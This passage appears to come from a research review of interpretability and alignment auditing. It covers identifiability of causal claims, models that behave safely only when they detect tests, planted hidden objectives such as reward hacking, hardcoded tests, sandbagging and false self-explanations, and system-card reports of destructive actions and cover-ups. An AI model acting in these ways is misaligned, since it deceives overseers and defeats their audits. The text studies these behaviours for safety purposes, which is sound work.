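| Counterfactual | Takes one prompt that led to harmful compliance and determines what change would have caused a refusal | This change would have caused a refusal in this case | The same change would work on other prompts |

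These activations may correlate with refusal only because an earlier layer encodes some other concept, such as the topic of the request, that affects both. Intervening on the activations can rule this out, but it doesn't show that their layer is necessary, since the model may have other ways to produce a refusal.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in practice, because they depend on what the researcher holds fixed. That seems too pessimistic for a single run of a network, since a researcher can repeat the run exactly with one edit. Finding an edit that changes only the intended concept is harder, and the false gender feature shows how this can go wrong.

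### A rule for disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a publication rule based on economics, where authors routinely state the assumptions behind a causal claim. Under their rule, a paper would:

- say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports the claim;
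- list its assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence;
- test each core assumption, show how the results would change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
- discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

For example, a paper about the circuit for the "Juana and Kristi" task would have to state that the circuit includes every route the model uses to pick the name, and that replacing activations doesn't switch on routes that are normally inactive.

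To show that the rule is needed, Lin and Liu examined 10 well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on such assumptions. Five cited a good test score, such as a large effect from an intervention, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more partly did so. The other two clearly separated whether the score was good from whether the causal claim was true, and both were about failures of interpretability methods.

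In a larger sample of 30 papers, two readers found the same substitution in 19 or 26, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They found no section on assumptions in any of the 30, but this is weak evidence because they read only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, and abstracts rarely show which sections a paper contains. The readers agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu also chose the original 10 papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the survey can't establish how common the problem is.

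Listing assumptions under this rule would have told readers that the choice between explanations of the XOR network was still open, though it wouldn't have reduced the number of explanations. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections listing assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that authors name real assumptions and ways to test them.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

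Some researchers doubt that any of this matters if a method works. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has largely given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team instead recommends judging research by proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for a larger goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince you that you had made progress towards that goal.

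Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognizing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behavior about 8% of the time. The researchers could learn that the original result was misleading without having a unique explanation of how the model recognizes tests.

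The example partly supports the pragmatic view. The intervention showed that the model could misbehave in situations where it had seemed safe. But we can take 8% as the rate at which it would misbehave when it didn't suspect a test only if the subtraction removed that suspicion without also weakening, say, the model's reluctance to cause harm. This is again a question of which explanations the intervention lets us distinguish.

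Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that still holds outside the task. They argue that several internal explanations may account for the same success but imply different behavior when the inputs change, and cite probes that were built on sparse autoencoder features and failed on data unlike their training data.

Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind were similarly disappointed. They had predicted that such probes would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. The team draws the opposite lesson, however, because it learned this from a proxy task, after spending months improving reconstruction scores and learning little about whether the features were useful.

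Both readings of that result are reasonable, and which matters more depends on whether researchers can sample the new conditions. If they can, they can test the method there directly and don't need a unique explanation. Otherwise, as with jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, they need some reason to expect the method to keep working. If they know which explanations remain possible, they can at least see how it might fail. Even a proof of identifiability wouldn't fully solve the problem, because its assumptions can also stop holding when the inputs change.

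## What can an auditor conclude from a model's features?

Auditors look inside a model because its behavior in tests may not show how it will behave in use. The problem is worst when the model can distinguish tests from use, since it could then behave well only in tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as an identifiability problem for policies rather than representations.

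### When good behavior fits several policies

In this theory, a policy gives the probability π(a | h, z) that the agent takes action a after a history h of messages and actions. Here z is any clue about whether the agent is in a test, such as a standard opening instruction. The theorem assumes that the tests cover only a finite set of histories, that policies can depend on the clue, and that at least two policies agree in every tested situation but differ in others.

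An auditor then can't use the tests to distinguish those two policies. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the agent's actions, averaged over the clues a test may contain. The probabilities of the tester's messages don't depend on the policy, and both policies give the same probabilities to the actions, so each record is equally likely under both. Running more tests of the same kind would only give more precise estimates of the same probabilities.

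Most of this conclusion already follows from the third assumption. It would hold without any clue, but the clue gives such a pair of policies a simple way to arise. In Santos-Grueiro's simulation, an agent must cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always has guardrails in tests, but only half the time in use. One policy always takes the safe path, while another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In tests of 100,000 episodes each, the safe policy failed 0.009% of the time and the risky one 0.008%. In use, the safe policy failed 0.024% of the time and the risky one 48.4%.

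Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions announced a test and another when they announced deployment. It chose correctly on every new prompt that kept the announcement's original wording. When the announcement was reworded, it was right only 16% of the time and gave no valid label in two thirds of cases. Santos-Grueiro argues that because the model was easy to train this way, a preference for simple solutions won't rule out policies that switch between test and deployment behavior. The result shows that a model can learn such a switch, but because the training rewarded it directly, it doesn't show that ordinary training tends to produce one. The failures also suggest that rewording the announcement can expose a crude switch.

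An agent's behavior can differ between tests and real use only to the extent that the agent can tell them apart from its observations. If the two are equally likely and the observations carry I nats of information about which one the agent is in, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I). A clue that is right 55% of the time carries 0.005 nats, so the limit is 10 percentage points. For a clue that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 86 points. Making tests resemble real use therefore limits hidden differences in behavior, and it requires no access to the model's internals. Even a 10-point difference could be serious, though, if the action is disabling a safety check.

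Another response is to measure the ambiguity. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain a language model's outputs. It assumes that reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features, and it compares a model's outputs before and after it was trained to be less toxic. It takes a narrowing distribution as evidence that less ambiguity remains.

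But their approximation treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent, which can hide the ambiguity. Suppose two features always differ by the same amount in the data, so only the sum of their weights matters. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the distribution is roughly Gaussian, the reported variances can fall to 0.01 while the true variances stay at about 0.5. If all the outputs come from tests, even a correct distribution describes only the reward the model appears to pursue in tests.

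### Does access to the internals settle it?

Santos-Grueiro proposes adding internal states to the test record. An auditor could then distinguish the safe policy from the test-dependent one, even though their actions are the same, if their internal states have different distributions in some tested situation.

Two training runs that learned the same safe policy can have different internal states, because one representation may be a rotation of the other. Finding a difference in internal states is therefore not enough for an audit unless the auditor knows which differences go with which policy.

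Two networks that would behave differently outside the tests may also have identical activations in every test. Suppose the network that crosses the bridge has a unit with the value max(0, 0.9 − d), where d is the density of guardrails. In tests, d is always above 0.9, so the unit stays at 0. In one version of the network the unit has no outgoing connections, and in another it triggers the shortcut. All the activations recorded in tests are the same for both versions, so the theorem applies to the longer records as well.

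An auditor with access to the weights could notice the connection, or run the network on a bridge without guardrails. The weights in principle determine how the network responds to every input, but the auditor still has to guess which inputs to try and what the internal quantities mean. Internal access therefore restores identifiability only if the internal evidence favors one reading over the others. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can provide such evidence, and regards it as an open problem to show that a feature reflects robust alignment rather than a superficial heuristic.

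### Auditing one claim

Suppose an auditor has to check the claim "this maintenance agent tracks engine wear." The agent learned from reward alone, in a simulator like the one in the turbofan study, where fouling masks wear in the sensor readings. The auditor first trains a copy of the agent's network to predict wear, using the true values as labels. If the copy predicts wear accurately for new engines, the sensor readings contain the information and the architecture can represent it.

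The auditor then fits a linear probe to the agent's own activations and tests the probe on engines it hasn't seen. Older engines tend to be more worn, so the auditor compares the result with that of a probe given only the engine's hours of operation.

If the agent's probe clearly beats this baseline, wear can be decoded from the agent's activations, at least for engines like those in the test. Someone could then use the probe as a wear gauge. This doesn't show that the agent uses the information, or that the probe will work on a new type of engine.

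If the probe fails even though the labeled copy succeeded, the agent may have discarded information about wear because its reward hardly depended on it, as the agent in the turbofan study did. It may instead have needed the information but failed to learn it, like many of Allchin's agents. Or it may store the information in another layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Training on reward alone never requires the activations to represent wear, so the failure doesn't show whether the problem lies with the probe, the agent or neither.

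The auditor can narrow this down by changing only the wear in the simulator and checking whether the agent's actions change. If they do, the agent responds to wear in some way, whatever the probe found. If they don't, the auditor can work out the best reward an agent could earn if the sensors carried no trace of wear. If that is close to the best possible reward, the agent didn't need to track wear. If it is much lower, the agent has failed to learn something it needed.

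A probe may succeed even though editing the activations along its direction doesn't change the agent's action. This shows that edits of that size, at that layer, don't affect the action in the tested situations. The agent may still use wear. If it orders an overhaul only when wear exceeds 0.8, raising the decoded value from 0.3 to 0.5 shouldn't change the action. The network may also hold a second copy of the information, or the probe may have found the wrong direction. The auditor should therefore make edits that cross the threshold where the decision should change, and measure the probabilities of the actions as well as the action chosen.

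Finally, the edits may change the action as predicted while random edits of the same size don't. The agent's decisions then depend on that direction, but "wear" may still be the wrong name for it. Suppose the agent orders an overhaul whenever total efficiency loss, the sum of wear and fouling, exceeds 1. If wear and fouling vary equally and independently, a probe on this total explains half of the variance in wear. Raising the total also triggers an overhaul, just as raising wear should. But the agent also orders an overhaul for an engine with wear of 0.2 and fouling of 0.9, which only needs cleaning. Comparing engines with the same total but different wear would reveal the mistake. Even if the claim passed that test, it would hold only for the conditions tested, and the agent could still reach the same decision in other ways.

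An auditor might instead look for wear in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Failing to find it is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature, because SAEs missed most of the known features in the more realistic artificial tests described earlier. The dictionary may also have split wear among several entries, or someone may have mislabeled the right one. A probe trained on the true values is a more direct test, but its failure would also be ambiguous.

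### Models with planted behaviors

For language models, researchers test auditing tools on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had human teams investigate one such model without telling them its flaw. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective, which was a form of reward hacking. It contrasts this with a 2025 auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access (prompts and outputs only) wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Four teams are too few to compare tools, and participants can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

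AuditBench makes the game repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Each has one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behavior into a model using either example conversations or documents describing the behavior, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the behavior, so the score measures how well a tool produces leads, not whether the auditor reached a firm conclusion.

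| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text; helper writes the prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages; helper writes the prompts | 53.2% |
| Model finishes answers that a helper has started | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

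The helper is a second language model that produces many varied prompts. All three of the best tools are therefore black-box methods.

White-box tools, which use the model's internals, helped mainly when the model had learned the planted behavior from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. For those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

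SAEs did help in some cases. One group of models was skeptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs without an SAE and 8 of 16 with one. Features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and the evidence of bias came from the models' answers. Another model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the test cases. The SAE found a relevant feature, about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

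Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) examine in *Pando* how much a model's own explanations reveal. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed fields. Each hidden decision rule used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and the output of at most one tool, then had to predict decisions on new cases.

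| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The only white-box methods that reliably helped were gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each field would affect the decision, and relevance patching, which refines this idea. When explanations were truthful, asking the model worked best. This fits a bound that Zhong and colleagues prove. If a tool's output carries I nats of information about the decision beyond the examples and the explanation, it can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2). When the explanation is complete and truthful, I is zero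 and the tool cannot raise that accuracy.

Pando also shows why a missing dictionary feature proves little. Scores based on SAE features separated the fields in the rule from the others no better than chance, even though the networks clearly depended on the rule's fields. Gradient scores from the same networks separated them fairly well. The dictionaries also predated the fine-tuning, so there was no reason to expect them to contain a feature for the planted rule.

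Finding the right fields didn't reveal the whole rule, because the auditor still had to work out the thresholds and how the fields combined. When the rule used four fields, relevance patching raised the score for naming them from 34% to 57%, but it raised the accuracy of the predictions only from 57% to 61%.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, question whether such models are realistic enough to test tools on. Planting a behavior can damage a model's other abilities. In a sample of 80 Pando models that had learned no explanation, chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. One had learned to output only "yes" or "no" and gave no reason when asked. Damage like this makes asking for an explanation look less useful than it would on a normal model, so it may account for some of the advantage of white-box tools in the "no explanation" column.

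Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to have one of three medical biases, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 models that showed their bias reliably. With black-box access, it tended to do better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.79. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding age bias.

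Wang and colleagues conclude that how well a model keeps its original abilities predicts how much a tool will reveal, but the direction of the relationship varied. Among models with racial bias, an internal readout revealed more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with gender bias, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (−0.40). The loss of abilities during training can therefore distort a comparison of tools, and there is no simple correction. The researchers recommend reducing this loss, for example by blending the trained weights with the original ones. In one model with age bias, a blend with 20% of the original weights kept the bias at full strength.

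Researchers know which behaviors they planted, so they can count the ones an audit misses. It is unclear how well the results carry over to flaws that arise naturally. Zhong and colleagues argue that failure in their simple setting is a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits, but that holds only if planted behaviors are easier to find than natural flaws. They may be, since Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually readable traces. But training the model not to confess, damaged abilities and outdated dictionaries all make planted behaviors harder to find.

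Every target in these benchmarks also has something planted in it, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would flag a harmless model. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden flaw, and an audit flags 58% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. Only 23% of the flagged models would have the flaw, as would 2.4% of the models that passed.

### Internal features in published assessments

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published assessment of the model, Anthropic examined the internal representations behind destructive actions and cover-ups. It also tested what happened when it suppressed the representations associated with recognizing a test. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card, the model internally treated about 6.5% of the turns in audits as safety tests without any sign of this in its words. The SAE analyses used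 early versions of the model, so they may not describe the released one. *Section 4b*, another page of the summary, describes a pipeline that used SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking to flag training transcripts.

In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. An auditor can observe the actions directly, but the claim about awareness depends on the model's features. An active feature labeled "transgressive action" would show only that the concept can be decoded from the model's activations. To show that the model recognizes the transgression, an auditor would also need evidence that the label is right and that the feature doesn't just respond to something related, such as the topic of rules.

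Internal evidence plays a smaller part in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1. The summary of the alignment findings relies on an automated behavioral audit, monitoring of internal use, and external testing. The white-box analyses take up about four of the alignment chapter's 49 pages, in a section on how reliable the assessment is. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests, which are behavioral evidence. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what appears in their written reasoning, which makes checks that don't depend on that reasoning more valuable.

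Outside reviewers have less to work with. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its aim was to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not to evaluate the models. This kind of review can find that a claim about a feature lacks support, but it can't check whether the feature is what Anthropic takes it to be.

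### True features, stable features or accurate predictions

Researchers disagree about what an audit needs from internal evidence. Santos-Grueiro considers interpretability necessary for ruling out test-dependent policies, which implies that auditors have to identify the mechanism correctly. Pando instead scores a tool by how much it improves predictions of the model's decisions, so a tool can be useful even if its output doesn't correspond to any true feature. The results so far favor Pando's standard for finding problems, since the most successful tools in AuditBench didn't use the model's internals and the best ones in Pando didn't need a dictionary of features.

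Stability, a standard between these two, requires independent training runs or independent auditors to arrive at the same description. A developer needs this to keep using the same labeled alarm after retraining a model. But models with the same description can behave differently, as Liu (2026) found with reinforcement learning agents in *Auditability Is Not One Property*.

Liu trained eight agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, then summarized each one as a set of rules. The rules divide the possible states into 256 cells and give the agent's usual action in each. On average, two agents shared 56% of the rules that appeared in either one's set. One pair had 77 cells in common, with the same action in all of them. Yet on 10,000 new states, those two agents chose the same action only 51.38% of the time. Always guessing each agent's most common action would have been right 51.32% of the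 time.

A likely reason is that each cell covers many states, and an agent that balances well spends most of its time near the point where the correct push changes direction. Liu concludes that overlap between rules is no evidence of agreement in behavior. The result doesn't support a claim that broad, because the agreement test covered only one pair of agents on one task, but it does show that overlap doesn't guarantee agreement.

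A second task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, showed that a description also has to match how people will run the agent. Liu first took the rules from training, when the agents chose actions partly at random, and built from them a combined policy that always picked the most reliable rule. This policy scored −443, where −500 is the worst possible. When Liu instead took the rules from the agents' deterministic choices, the same method scored −142.

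The standard an audit must meet depends on its claim. To find a flaw that appears in testable conditions, an auditor needs only a tool that produces good leads, because the auditor can confirm them by observing the model's behavior. An auditor who claims that a model will behave well when it no longer detects a test can't simply check that prediction, because the check is another test. One solution is to make tests so realistic that the model can hardly distinguish them from real use. Another is to suppress the model's internal recognition of tests, as Anthropic has done. This requires even an auditor who only wants to predict behavior to identify at least one feature correctly.
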